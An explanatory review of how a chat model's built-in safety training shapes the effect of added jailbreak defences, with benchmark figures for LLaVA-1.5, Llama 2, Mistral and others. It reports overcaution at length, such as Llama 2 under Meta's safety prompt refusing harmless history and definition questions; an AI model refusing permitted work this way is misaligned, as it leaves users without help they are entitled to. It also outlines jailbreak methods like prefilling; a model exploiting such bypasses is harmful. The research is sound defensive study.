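# How a language model's built-in safety training changes what added defences achieve

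## Built-in safety, added defences and how both are measured

In *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026), Shen, Lv and colleagues added a short safety reminder to models' prompts. On Vicuna, an open chat model from 2023, the reminder cut the success rate of one automated attack from 76% to 36%. On Llama 3.1, a later model from Meta, it cut that rate only from 10% to 6%, while the share of questions the model handled wrongly on a test that mixes safe and unsafe questions rose from 15.6% to 32.4%.

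Developers train chat models to refuse requests for harmful help. A model's built-in safety is what its own training leads it to refuse and to answer. Whoever runs the model can then protect it further with added defences, such as an instruction in the prompt, a change in how the model picks its words, or a separate filter. Researchers usually test a new defence on a handful of models and report how much it reduces the number of harmful answers. That reduction depends heavily on which models they picked.

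### Where refusals come from

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large corpus. The result is a base model, which has no particular habit of refusing requests. Developers then fine-tune it on requests paired with good answers (supervised fine-tuning). When the pairs include harmful requests answered with refusals, the model learns to refuse requests of that kind. Preference training usually follows. People, or a model standing in for them, compare two answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from these comparisons and scores the chat model's answers. Direct preference optimisation trains the chat model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

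Both stages can teach a model something unintended. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) suspect that words like "killing" appeared mostly in harmful examples in Llama 2's safety training, so the model learned to refuse requests just because they contained those words. They could not check this because Meta has not published the training data.

An experiment in *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows more clearly how much the fine-tuning data matters. It compared copies of the same base model, Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on different data. One copy, fine-tuned on a general mix of instructions, responded safely to all the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. Another, fine-tuned only on worked reasoning examples generated by the model DeepSeek-R1, responded safely to 17%. The second copy also gave useful answers to 97% of harmless requests that look toxic,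 against 57% for the first.

Released models differ just as widely. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 open models from thirteen families and found no consistent link between size and safety. Release date was also a poor guide to safety. Seed-OSS-36B, released in August 2025, did worse than Llama 3.1 8B, which was more than a year older. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, tended to weaken built-in safety. On AdvBench requests that ended with a nudge towards compliance, Llama 3.1 70B's rate of harmful responses rose from 7.9% to 58.6% after distillation on reasoning data.

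Some models get their caution mostly from other models. Vicuna learned to chat from another chatbot's answers, so it learned to refuse only to the extent that those answers included refusals. Something similar seems to happen in models that accept images. In *MOSSBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) note that open models of this type had generally had little safety training on images, yet some still refused up to 16% of harmless image questions, probably because the language model inside them had been safety-trained.

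### Where an added defence acts

The easiest defences to add change the prompt and leave the model's weights as they are. A system reminder is an instruction to behave responsibly or to put safety before helpfulness, sometimes with a few worked examples. Other methods paraphrase the user's request, or have the model state the intention behind it before answering. A reminder can only trigger refusing behaviour that the model already has, so a model that never learned to refuse a certain kind of request may well answer it anyway.

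Decoding defences change how the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word). SafeDecoding runs an "expert" next to the original model, namely a copy with extra safety fine-tuning, and blends the two sets of predictions:

P(y) = p_b(y) + α · (p_e(y) − p_b(y))

Here p_b(y) is the probability that the base model (in this formula, the model being protected) gives to the next token y, p_e(y) is the expert's probability, and α sets how far the result moves towards the expert. If the base model gives a refusing first word a probability of 10% and the expert gives it 90%, an α of 0.5 yields 50%. The method depends little on the protected model's own safety, but it needs access to the token probabilities and a good expert with the same vocabulary. When Shen and colleagues replaced the original expert with one trained on different data, the success rate of one attack on Vicuna rose from 4%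 to 62%.

A third group relies on the model's own judgement of harm. Self-Exam has the model reread its answer and say whether it is harmful. Other methods have the model rate the request before answering, or infer its judgement from a pattern in its internal activations called the refusal direction. These defences depend most on built-in safety, because a model that is bad at recognising harm will let its own harmful answers through.

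A separate filter, usually a guard model, blocks requests or answers that it classifies as harmful and leaves the model itself unchanged. It does not rely on the protected model's behaviour to block them, but the number of harmful answers left to catch still depends on that model. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls filters "external" and all other defences "internal". The internal class includes further safety fine-tuning, which fits poorly there because it changes the built-in safety itself.

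### Counting harmful answers and needless refusals

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, so lower is safer. Some papers instead report the defence success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model blocks. With the same judge and the same requests, the two add up to 100%. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Papers often report the share it answers instead, called the response rate or compliance rate.

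These definitions depend on judgements about what counts as harmful and what counts as a refusal, and another language model usually makes them. In their 32-model study, Li and colleagues call a reasoning model's response unsafe if either its written-out reasoning or its final answer contains harmful content. By that rule, Qwen3-32B gave unsafe responses to 21.9% of the prompts in one test set. The figure is 13.3% if only final answers are counted.

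Refusals are also hard to count. Röttger and colleagues read every response by hand and separated full refusals from partial ones, in which the model objects and then answers anyway. For Llama 2 with its original safety prompt, they counted 59.6% full or partial refusals of safe questions. On the same responses, matching stock phrases such as "I cannot" gave 48.4%, and using GPT-4 as a judge gave 36%. Phrase matching can also overcount refusals. It counted a condolence for a dead hamster as a refusal because the response began with "I'm sorry".

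Zhang and colleagues add a middle category for responses that engage with a request while leaving out anything harmful. Their "useful safety rate" counts such a response as a success for both harmful and harmless requests. This is a sensible way to score one answer, but a model that gave the same cautious, partial answer to everything would score 100% on both kinds of request without distinguishing between them.

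A harmful request can be made plainly or through a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model answer what it would normally refuse. Four attacks recur in the experiments: GCG, which adds a string of text found by automated search to the request; PAIR, which uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly; AutoDAN, which searches for effective jailbreak prompts by an evolutionary method; and prefilling, which begins the model's answer with a few compliant words. Results depend heavily on the attack. In tests by Shen and colleagues, undefended Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to none of the GCG prompts but to half of those with a ten-token prefill. One explanation, which Zhang and colleagues take from earlier work, is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, so an attacker who supplies those tokens gets past most of the protection.

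For over-refusal, three test sets do most of the work:

- XSTest has 250 safe questions of ten types, all of which share vocabulary with unsafe ones (how to kill a Python process), and 200 unsafe counterparts with small edits (how to kill a person). The questions are short and in English. Röttger and colleagues warn that a bad score reveals a weakness but a good score proves little.
- FalseReject has about 16,000 harmless requests that look toxic, in 44 categories, including a test set of 1,100 that people checked. Language models wrote the requests, and the pipeline kept a request only if at least one model refused it. Refusal rates on it therefore run high by design. A fixed group of models refused 40% of FalseReject on average, against 12% of XSTest.
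- MOSSBench has 300 harmless questions about images. In some the image holds something that only looks dangerous, such as a model dinosaur; in some it shows harm in order to condemn it; and in the rest the model has to miss the obvious meaning to find any harm, as when a girl holds a parrot and the user asks about putting "it" in a cage. A matching set adds explicit malice to the same scenes.

### Two meanings of "weakly aligned"

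A weakly aligned model often answers harmful requests when it has no added defences, while a strongly aligned model rarely does. The term "weakly aligned" covers two faults that need different remedies. A model can have a low refusal tendency, meaning that it seldom refuses anything, or poor separation, meaning that its tendency to refuse is barely stronger for harmful requests than for harmless ones.

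The set-up that Long and colleagues use illustrates the difference. In it, a model gives each request a probability of refusal and refuses if that probability is 0.5 or above. Suppose one model gives harmful requests 0.4 and harmless ones 0.1, while another gives both kinds 0.4. Both models answer everything, so their attack success rates are identical. A defence that adds 0.2 to every probability makes the first model refuse only harmful requests, which rise to 0.6 while harmless ones rise to 0.3, but it makes the second model refuse everything. Long and colleagues call this uniform increase a safety shift. They use "harmfulness discrimination" for a widening of the gap between the probabilities for harmful and harmless requests.

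The instruction-tuned Mistral 7B of 2023 comes close to the first of these models. Röttger and colleagues found that it fully refused 47 of the 200 unsafe questions in XSTest (23.5%) and 2 of the 250 safe ones (0.8%), so nearly all its full refusals were of unsafe questions. Mistral described the model as intentionally unmoderated.

Llama 3.1 has the opposite problem, because it refuses too many harmless requests. It gives harmful answers to few PAIR prompts, but in tests by Shen and colleagues it responded usefully to only 22% of the harmless FalseReject requests, compared with 79% for Vicuna. Even if it refused every harmful request of the same style, its refusal rate for harmful requests would be at most 22 points higher than its rate for harmless ones. In discussing over-refusal, Shen and colleagues call both Llama 3.1 and Vicuna weakly aligned, which makes sense only if the phrase means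 that a model separates harmful from harmless requests poorly.

### What an added defence can do

Under-protection is an attack success rate that stays high after a defence is added. Long and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that answers questions about images, on harmful queries from a test set called MM-SafetyBench. The model blocked 6% of them with no added defence and 12% with a reminder to be responsible. The reminder doubled the defence success rate, but 88% of the harmful queries still got through.

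Added defences can also make the same model refuse too many harmless queries. When Long and colleagues replaced the image with a written caption and also added the reminder, LLaVA-1.5-7B blocked 96% of the harmful queries but answered only 25% of the harmless ones, down from 98% with no defence. Testing only on harmful queries would miss this drop and make the defence look excellent.

An added defence may have little room to improve a strongly aligned model. In tests by Shen and colleagues, undefended Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, gave harmful answers 0% of the time under GCG and 6% under AutoDAN. With a self-reminder, the rates were 0% and 4%. This ceiling effect makes it hard to tell whether the defence works. The effect depends on the attack as well as the model. Under PAIR, undefended Qwen3 gave harmful answers 26% of the time, and the same reminder reduced the rate to 14%.

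When a model already refuses nearly all harmful requests, an added defence can do little more to block them, but it can still make the model refuse even more harmless requests than it already does. Llama 2 is the clearest example. Röttger and colleagues found that, without a system prompt, it fully refused 97.5% of the unsafe XSTest questions and 14% of the safe ones. With Meta's original safety prompt, it fully refused 99.5% and 38%. The prompt therefore turned four partial refusals of unsafe questions into full ones and made the model fully refuse 60 more safe questions. Llama 2 did not fully comply with any unsafe question, with or without the prompt.

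Commercial chatbots may show the same stacking, though the evidence is less direct. On MOSSBench, Li and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus refused 31% of the harmless image questions through Anthropic's programming interface and 76% on its public website. Gemini refused 35% through the interface and 64% on the website. They suspect that the websites have stricter policies or extra filters, but could not inspect either product to confirm this. GPT-4o refused less often on its website, at 2% compared with 8% through the interface.

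## Twenty-eight defences on LLaVA-1.5, a model that rarely refuses

LLaVA-1.5's developers connected an image encoder to Vicuna and then fine-tuned Vicuna on questions and answers about pictures. That fine-tuning made it refuse less. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, gave both models the same XSTest questions without any image. Vicuna 7B answered 9.5% of the unsafe questions and 74% of the safe ones, while LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 26.5% and 91%. An automatic classifier flagged 247 unsafe examples in LLaVA's training data, but retraining without them only reduced the share of unsafe questions it answered from 26.5% to 22.5%. The flagged examples explain only part of the change, although the classifier probably missed some unsafe examples.

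In work first released in February 2025, Long and colleagues tested 28 defences (13 single defences and 15 combinations) on the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5. They counted refusals and also wanted to know whether each defence worked through a safety shift or through harmfulness discrimination.

### Turning an answer into a yes-or-no decision

A written answer shows whether a model refused but not how close it came to doing the opposite. Long and colleagues therefore placed each query inside a second prompt and asked the model to decide, on ethical and legal grounds only, whether it would comply or refuse, and to reply with a 0 or a 1. They recorded the probability the model gave to the digit for refusal. Since a model may be biased towards one digit, they asked twice with the meanings swapped and took the average. This average is the refusal probability, written p(x) for a query x, or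 p(x; δ) when a defence δ is in place.

Their first measure is the mean shift, which they calculate separately for harmful and harmless queries:

mean shift = E[p(x; δ)] − E[p(x)]

E is the average over all queries of one kind. A large shift means the model has become more cautious, which is desirable for harmful queries but suggests over-refusal for harmless ones.

The other measure is the distance change:

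distance change = Dist(P_harmless^δ, P_harmful^δ) − Dist(P_harmless, P_harmful)

Each P is the full distribution of refusal probabilities for one kind of query, and the superscript δ marks the distributions with the defence in place. Dist measures how far apart two distributions are, for example by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they overlap less. A safety shift produces positive mean shifts on both kinds of query with little distance change, whereas harmfulness discrimination produces a positive distance change.

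Without a defence, LLaVA-1.5-13B's average refusal probability was 0.60 for harmful queries and 0.41 for harmless ones. A reminder to be responsible raised these averages to 0.72 and 0.47, mean shifts of 0.12 and 0.06. Fine-tuning on safety data raised them to 0.69 and 0.48. Replacing the image with a written caption gave 0.71 and 0.40, and increased the distance between the two distributions from 0.50 to 0.59. Long and colleagues conclude that reminders and safety fine-tuning mostly cause a safety shift, while rewriting the query improves discrimination. Adding random noise, for instance by masking part of the image or swapping words, had little effect. They attribute this to noise defences being designed to disrupt attacks that themselves depend on noise.

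In these results, the defences don't fit the two labels neatly. The reminder widened the gap between the two averages from 0.19 to 0.25. Having the model state the user's intention first, which is supposed to be a discrimination defence, also produced a gap of 0.25, but it lowered both averages, to 0.55 and 0.30, making the model more willing to answer harmful queries as well as harmless ones. The distances also vary slightly between the paper's charts. With safety fine-tuning, the distance is 0.54 in one chart and 0.57 in another, a difference of 0.03, which is as large as the reminder's entire change in distance.

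### What happened to the real answers

Long and colleagues also had both models write actual answers. They took 634 harmful queries from MM-SafetyBench. In these queries, the harmful words appear at the bottom of the image and not in the question, which might only ask for the steps to make "this product". MM-SafetyBench has no harmless queries, so they added 450 from another source. They also took 240 harmless queries and 196 openly harmful ones from MOSSBench. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I am sorry".

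The table gives the percentage of harmful queries blocked, followed by the percentage of harmless queries answered.

| Defence | 7B, MM-SafetyBench | 7B, MOSSBench | 13B, MM-SafetyBench | 13B, MOSSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 / 98 | 14 / 97 | 10 / 97 | 30 / 96 |
| Responsibility reminder | 12 / 96 | 32 / 96 | 18 / 96 | 47 / 92 |
| Six worked examples in the prompt | 15 / 97 | 37 / 95 | 25 / 96 | 52 / 92 |
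| Safety fine-tuning (SPA-VL and general data) | 20 / 95 | 50 / 88 | 13 / 98 | 49 / 88 |
| Caption added, image kept | 9 / 98 | 21 / 98 | 12 / 97 | 27 / 94 |
| Caption, image removed | 16 / 95 | 34 / 94 | 22 / 93 | 45 / 89 |
| Worked examples and safety fine-tuning | 60 / 90 | 65 / 77 | 56 / 92 | 67 / 70 |
| Caption and reminder, image kept | 34 / 96 | 53 / 79 | 33 / 96 | 50 / 82 |
| Caption and reminder, image removed | 96 / 25 | 93 / 16 | 60 / 80 | 72 / 72 |

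On MM-SafetyBench, the 7B model still answered at least 80% of harmful queries with each defence in the table used on its own. SafeDecoding, which steers the model's word choices towards those of a safety-tuned copy, blocked only 8% of them. The same defences blocked more harmful queries on MOSSBench, where the harm is easier to see. They also made the model refuse more harmless queries there, because those queries are designed to look suspicious. Safety fine-tuning cut the share of harmless queries the 7B model answered from 97% to 88% on MOSSBench, but by only three points on MM-SafetyBench.

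Some combinations did far better than their parts. On the 7B model, worked examples alone blocked 15% of harmful MM-SafetyBench queries and safety fine-tuning alone blocked 20%. If the two had worked independently of each other, together they would have blocked 32%. They blocked 60%, and the model still answered 90% of harmless queries. Both count as safety-shift defences, so on the paper's account the pair should have pushed up refusals of harmless queries too. It did so on MOSSBench, where answers to harmless queries fell to 77%. (The paper calls combinations within one mechanism "inter-mechanism" and combinations across the two "intra-mechanism", the reverse of what most readers would expect.)

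Captioning combined with the reminder is the clearest case of one defence affecting models differently. With the image removed, the combination made the 7B model refuse most harmless MM-SafetyBench queries, but the 13B model still answered 80% of them and blocked 60% of the harmful ones. The 13B model had refused more often than the 7B model before any defence, so a model's initial refusal rate was a poor guide to how this defence would affect it.

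The reminder's wording may be part of the explanation. It tells the model to examine the image and to answer "I am sorry" if the content is unethical, illegal or dangerous. With no image to examine, the 7B model may have answered with the phrase it had just read, which the keyword count would record as a refusal whatever the query. Long and colleagues did not test this possibility, but it fits their other results, because neither removing the image nor adding the reminder caused much over-refusal alone, and the two together caused little on MM-SafetyBench when the image stayed.

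The response rate measures only whether the model was willing to answer, not how good the answer was, as Long and colleagues point out. On MM-Vet, a test of general ability with images, using the reminder together with captioning without the image lowered the 7B model's score from 29.1 to 24.4. Some of that loss could come from captions that leave out details needed to answer the question.

They also ran the defences on a small version of JailbreakV-28K, a set of harmful queries that includes text jailbreaks and harmful images. The undefended 7B model blocked 31% of them. The reminder raised this rate to 46%, and worked examples with safety fine-tuning raised it to 71%. Adding a caption while keeping the image lowered it to 27%. This test has no harmless queries, so it doesn't measure how often the defences block those too.

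### Fine-tuning on VLGuard

The most extreme results came from changing the model's training. VLGuard is a safety dataset that Zong and colleagues built from about 2,000 images. Each harmful image comes with an answer explaining why it is harmful, while each harmless image comes with two questions, one safe and one unsafe, so about two thirds of the roughly 3,000 training answers respond to something unsafe.

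Long and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard and on SPA-VL, a dataset that discusses safety at length but contains few outright refusals. They also tried adding 5,000 ordinary instruction examples from LLaVA's own training data. As above, each cell shows the percentages of harmful queries blocked and harmless queries answered.

| Fine-tuning data | MM-SafetyBench | MOSSBench |
|---|---|---|
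| None | 6 / 98 | 14 / 97 |
| SPA-VL | 24 / 96 | 58 / 78 |
| SPA-VL and general data | 20 / 95 | 50 / 88 |
| VLGuard | 100 / 9 | 90 / 21 |
| VLGuard and general data | 97 / 43 | 76 / 58 |

With VLGuard alone, the model went from refusing almost nothing to refusing almost everything. Adding general data made it answer more harmless queries, but reduced blocking of harmful ones slightly on MM-SafetyBench and more on MOSSBench. Long and colleagues rank defences by the plain average of the percentage of harmful queries blocked and the percentage of harmless queries answered, and by that score VLGuard alone (0.55) beats no defence (0.52). The average is a poor basis for choosing between them, because it rates a model that answers nearly every harmful query about as highly as one that refuses nearly every harmless query.

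The recipe seemed to reduce helpfulness much less when Zong and colleagues tested it themselves. They also saw over-refusal after training on VLGuard alone, with the model answering 42% of safe XSTest questions, down from 91%. But adding 5,000 general examples raised this to 81%, while answers to unsafe questions stayed low at 6%. On harmless image questions from VLGuard's own test set, the model's answers were as good as before. They were judged better than GPT-4V's 19.0% of the time, compared with 18.8% for the original model.

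The choice of test probably explains much of this disagreement. XSTest has no images, and the harmless questions in VLGuard's test set come from the same process as its training questions. Long and colleagues' queries come from elsewhere, so a model that had learned to refuse based on superficial cues would be more likely to respond wrongly to them. *Safety Mirage* (2025) reports direct evidence of such cues in a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on VLGuard mixed into its ordinary data. Changing the first word of an unsafe query from "Share" to "What" could get the model to answer it, and the opposite change could make the model refuse a harmless query.

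The form of the training answers may also matter. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares text models trained to give a stock refusal statement, a reason for refusing, or both. Models trained on reasons alone answered more harmless requests that look harmful. This fits the milder effect of SPA-VL, with its long discussions and few refusals, but SPA-VL and VLGuard differ in too many other ways to show that the form of the answers caused the difference.

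Safety training on text alone did little for harmful image queries. When Zong and colleagues replaced VLGuard with a text-only safety dataset, LLaVA went from answering 6.5% of harmful AdvBench requests to answering none, but it still answered 85% of unsafe instructions about harmless images, down from 87%. Forgetting Vicuna's refusals therefore does not fully explain LLaVA's weak protection on images, and restoring those refusals for text would not fix it.

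### Moving a threshold is not the same as separating requests

The following illustration uses invented numbers to compare the downside of a pure safety shift in a model with poor separation and in one with good separation.

Suppose a model gives every request a refusal score and refuses when the score is above some threshold. Scores for harmless requests are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for harmful requests have the same spread, but average 0.5 in a weak model and 3 in a strong one. A developer adds a defence that only lowers the threshold until the model refuses 90% of harmful requests.

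1. In any normal distribution, 90% of values lie above the point 1.28 standard deviations below the mean. The threshold therefore has to sit 1.28 below the average harmful score.
2. In the weak model, that puts it at 0.5 − 1.28 = −0.78. About 78% of harmless requests score above −0.78, so the model refuses 78% of them.
3. In the strong model, the threshold is 3 − 1.28 = 1.72. Only about 4% of harmless requests score above 1.72, so the model refuses 4% of them.

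Both models now have an attack success rate of 10%, but the weak model has become almost useless for harmless requests that resemble those in the test. Raising the threshold would restore harmless answers only by letting more harmful ones through.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, turns this picture into a measurement. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies it to refusals with two formulas:

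d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(FA)]

H is the share of harmful requests refused, and FA is the share of harmless requests refused. Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. The distance between the average harmful and harmless scores, in standard deviations, is d′. It is 0.5 for the weak model above and 3 for the strong one. The value c gives the threshold's position, and it falls as the model refuses more readily. Because Φ⁻¹ is infinite at 0% and 100%, the published analysis first adds a small correction to the counts.

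The undefended LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 6% of harmful MM-SafetyBench queries and 2% of harmless ones. This gives a d′ of −1.55 − (−2.05) = 0.5, the same as the weak model in the illustration. The percentages are rounded, so the true value could lie anywhere between about 0.4 and 0.7. The same calculation, without the correction, gives these estimates of d′ for the 7B model under several defences:

| Defence | MM-SafetyBench | MOSSBench |
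|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Responsibility reminder | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Worked examples and safety fine-tuning | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Caption and reminder, image removed | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| VLGuard and general data | 1.7 | 0.9 |

On MM-SafetyBench, the stronger defences made the model better at telling harmful queries from harmless ones, as well as more likely to refuse. Captioning plus the reminder blocked 96% of harmful queries and made the model refuse 75% of harmless ones. Changing only the refusal threshold to block as many harmful queries would have made it refuse about 89% of harmless ones. The improvement was small and did not hold on MOSSBench, where the same defence made the model worse at telling the two kinds of query apart, lowering d′ from 0.8 with no defence to 0.5. VLGuard alone also lowered it to about 0.5.

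The estimates also help explain the contrast between the 7B and 13B models. With captioning, the reminder and no image, the 7B model blocked 96% of harmful queries on MM-SafetyBench and answered 25% of harmless ones, while the 13B model blocked 60% and answered 80%. Both have a d′ of about 1.1, which means they separate harmful from harmless queries about equally well. Their results differ almost entirely because the 7B model has a lower threshold for refusing. Developers could in principle correct a badly placed threshold, for instance with a milder reminder, but that would not raise d′.

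Fine-tuning Vicuna on images seems to be the same kind of change in the opposite direction. In the XSTest results from Zong and colleagues, d′ is about 2.0 for both Vicuna 7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. LLaVA had become more willing to answer both safe and unsafe text questions, but it still distinguished between them as well as Vicuna did.

These calculations assume that scores for harmful and harmless requests are normally distributed with equal spread, and nobody has checked this for LLaVA. The harmful and harmless queries in MM-SafetyBench also come from different sources. A model could separate them by style or by the writing at the bottom of the image, which would raise d′ even if the model didn't recognise harm.

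### How far the two mechanisms can be trusted

The evidence for safety shift and harmfulness discrimination comes from the prompt that asks for a 0 or a 1, so it matters whether that decision matches what the model does when it answers. Long and colleagues say openly that they have not validated the method as a measure of the model's internal preferences. They compared the two tasks across 1,084 queries and found "high consistency" without a defence. Their counts, whose refusal totals match the 7B model's results, are less reassuring:

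| No defence | Would comply (0 or 1 prompt) | Would refuse (0 or 1 prompt) |
|---|---|---|
| Complied in its real answer | 870 | 165 |
| Refused in its real answer | 33 | 16 |

The two tasks agree on 82% of queries, but with these totals chance alone would produce about 80% agreement, because the model rarely refuses in either task. Of the 49 queries that the model actually refused, the classification prompt identified only 16.

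Defences made the mismatch worse. With six worked examples in the prompt, the model classified 1,058 of the 1,084 queries as ones it would refuse but refused 108. Across defences, the blocking rates in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.59. Raising the threshold for counting a classification as a refusal from 0.5 to 0.7 increased the correlation to 0.64. The classification prompt can help to rank defences roughly, but it cannot be used to predict how many queries a defended model will refuse.

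Average refusal probabilities also fail to identify the best combination, worked examples with safety fine-tuning. In real MM-SafetyBench answers, the 13B model with this pair blocked 56% of harmful queries and answered 92% of harmless ones. Its average refusal probabilities were 0.83 for harmful queries and 0.71 for harmless ones, a smaller gap than with no defence, which wrongly suggested that the pair would be poor at telling them apart.

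To see whether the mechanisms appear elsewhere, Long and colleagues repeated the classification analysis on three other models that accept images and on the text model Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the average refusal probability for harmful queries, then for harmless ones. The rewriting defence is captioning for the image models and stating the user's intention for Llama 3.1.

| Model | No defence | Worked examples | Rewritten query |
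|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.60 / 0.41 | 0.80 / 0.64 | 0.57 / 0.30 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral 7B) | 0.75 / 0.59 | 0.80 / 0.68 | 0.67 / 0.33 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.53 / 0.38 | 0.58 / 0.44 | 0.54 / 0.32 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.68 / 0.38 | 0.89 / 0.73 | 0.75 / 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.31 | 0.71 / 0.13 |

The direction of the effects was mostly consistent across models. Worked examples raised both averages in all five models, and rewriting the query lowered the harmless average in all five. The sizes varied widely, with worked examples raising the harmless average by 0.35 on Pixtral but only 0.06 on Qwen2-VL. On Qwen2-VL, worked examples also slightly narrowed the gap between the averages but increased the distance between the distributions from 0.54 to 0.67, more than captioning did. By the distance measure, a reminder was the better discrimination defence on that model.

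Llama 3.1 starts with by far the widest gap, 0.49 compared with 0.19 for LLaVA-1.5-13B, and its average on harmless questions stays well below 0.5 when worked examples are added. The threshold picture predicts this for a model with better built-in separation, but the evidence is weak because Llama 3.1 was tested on short text questions from XSTest, while the other four models were tested on images with harmful words written on them. The wider gap could reflect easier questions.

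Long and colleagues collected real answers from two sizes of one model family, both weakly aligned and built on a chatbot from 2023. They did not collect any from the other four models, so their results cannot show how any of the 28 defences would change a strongly aligned model's answers. They also left separate filters out of the comparison.

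## Safety instructions in the prompt, from Llama 2 to current models

The responsibility reminder that achieved so little on LLaVA-1.5 closely resembles one of the earliest published defences for chatbots. In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) put the user's query between two short instructions, a method they called self-reminder. The first instruction tells ChatGPT to answer responsibly and avoid harmful or misleading content, and the second repeats the warning. Nearly all the jailbreaks they collected told the model to play a character with no rules, and they hoped that instructions around the query would outweigh the role inside it.

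Neither instruction defines harm or explains how to refuse, so the model must have learned both in training. Xie and colleagues tested the reminder on four models with 580 prompts, each pairing one of 58 jailbreaks with one of 10 harmful requests.

| Model | Attack success, no reminder | Attack success, with reminder | Drop in points | Share of successful attacks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.2% | 19.3% | 48 | 71% |
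| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.7% | 15 | 77% |
| Llama 2 | 14.2% | 5.0% | 9 | 65% |
| Vicuna | 86.7% | 69.6% | 17 | 20% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that Vicuna, which had little safety training, benefited least, and that a reminder helps only a model that already has the relevant values. This holds for the last column, but Vicuna improved more than GPT-4 or Llama 2 in percentage points.

The threshold picture from the previous section gives a third way to compare the models. If refusal scores for harmful requests follow a normal curve, the reminder shifted ChatGPT's scores by about 1.3 standard deviations, GPT-4's by 0.8, and Vicuna's and Llama 2's by 0.6 each. Llama 2's scores shifted no more than Vicuna's, even though Llama 2 had far more safety training. ChatGPT's shift was the largest, but the choice of jailbreaks probably exaggerates it, because Xie and colleagues kept only those that had worked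 on undefended ChatGPT more than 20% of the time.

They also checked for side effects on harmless queries and found almost none. However, they tested only standard language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Models rarely refuse tasks like these, so the result is weak evidence about side effects on harmless requests that look dangerous.

### Llama 2 and Mistral with and without a safety prompt

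Meta released Llama 2 with a much longer default system prompt. It instructed the model to be as helpful as possible "while being safe" and listed kinds of content to avoid, from unethical to illegal. On XSTest, the prompt's main effect was to make the model refuse more safe questions. The share it fully or partly refused rose from 30% to 60%.

The safety prompt also made Llama 2 refuse questions that the model had handled well on its own. Röttger and colleagues found that full refusals rose from 4% to 40% for simple definitions, such as what LSD is, from 4% to 32% for questions about historical events, and from 60% to 96% for questions that mention violence in a harmless setting, such as a video game. Without the prompt, Llama 2 could explain why Hitler invaded Poland, but with it the model refused any question that mentioned Hitler. Meta dropped the prompt after Röttger and colleagues published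 early results and others also complained.

Without a safety prompt, Mistral 7B fully refused far fewer unsafe questions than Llama 2. Its developer's optional safety prompt tells the model to assist with care, respect and truth and to avoid harmful or prejudiced content. With this prompt, full refusals rose from 23.5% to 87.5% of unsafe questions and from 0.8% to 9.6% of safe ones. That is 128 more unsafe questions and 22 more safe ones, whereas nearly all of Llama 2's extra refusals were of safe questions.

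Llama 2's change looks like a pure safety shift, because its d′, the separation measure introduced above, was about 3.0 without the prompt and 2.9 with it. Mistral's d′ rose from about 1.7 to 2.5. If the prompt had only moved Mistral's threshold, the model would have had to refuse about 29% of safe questions to refuse 87.5% of unsafe ones, three times the share of safe questions it actually refused. But Mistral's starting d′ is based on just two refusals of safe questions, so the improvement in separation could be much smaller than it looks.

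Even with its safety prompt, Mistral fully answered seven of the 200 unsafe questions, and its refusals followed no clear principle. It refused to justify discrimination against Romani or non-binary people but justified discrimination against disabled and trans people. Röttger and colleagues call system prompts a crude and inconsistent way to steer a model, though they expected more capable models to respond better to them.

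Default prompts also distort comparisons between models. *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons* (2025) follows the experimental set-up of the SafeDecoding paper, which runs Llama 2 with Meta's original safety prompt but gives Vicuna a prompt that asks only for helpful, detailed and polite answers. The "undefended" Llama 2 therefore already has an added defence, and part of its lead over Vicuna may come from the prompt.

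### How a safety prompt moves a request inside the model

A model may answer a harmful request because it doesn't recognise the harm, or it may recognise the harm and answer anyway. A safety prompt could help in either case. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) examined models' internal activations to try to find out which problem safety prompts address.

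The researchers used GPT-3.5 to write 100 pairs of "How to" questions. Each pair has a harmful and a harmless question with the same verb, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge. This stops a model from telling them apart by format or verb alone. The researchers gave the questions to eight open chat models of about 7 billion parameters, both without a safety prompt and with each of three safety prompts (Meta's, Mistral's and a shortened version of Meta's).

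For each question, they recorded the model's top-layer activations at the last input token, just before the model starts to answer. They reduced these thousands of numbers to two, using the directions along which the questions differed most, and plotted each question as a point. A straight line largely separated harmful from harmless questions even without a safety prompt. Adding a safety prompt moved both groups in similar directions, usually partly along the refusal direction, and did not visibly pull them further apart.

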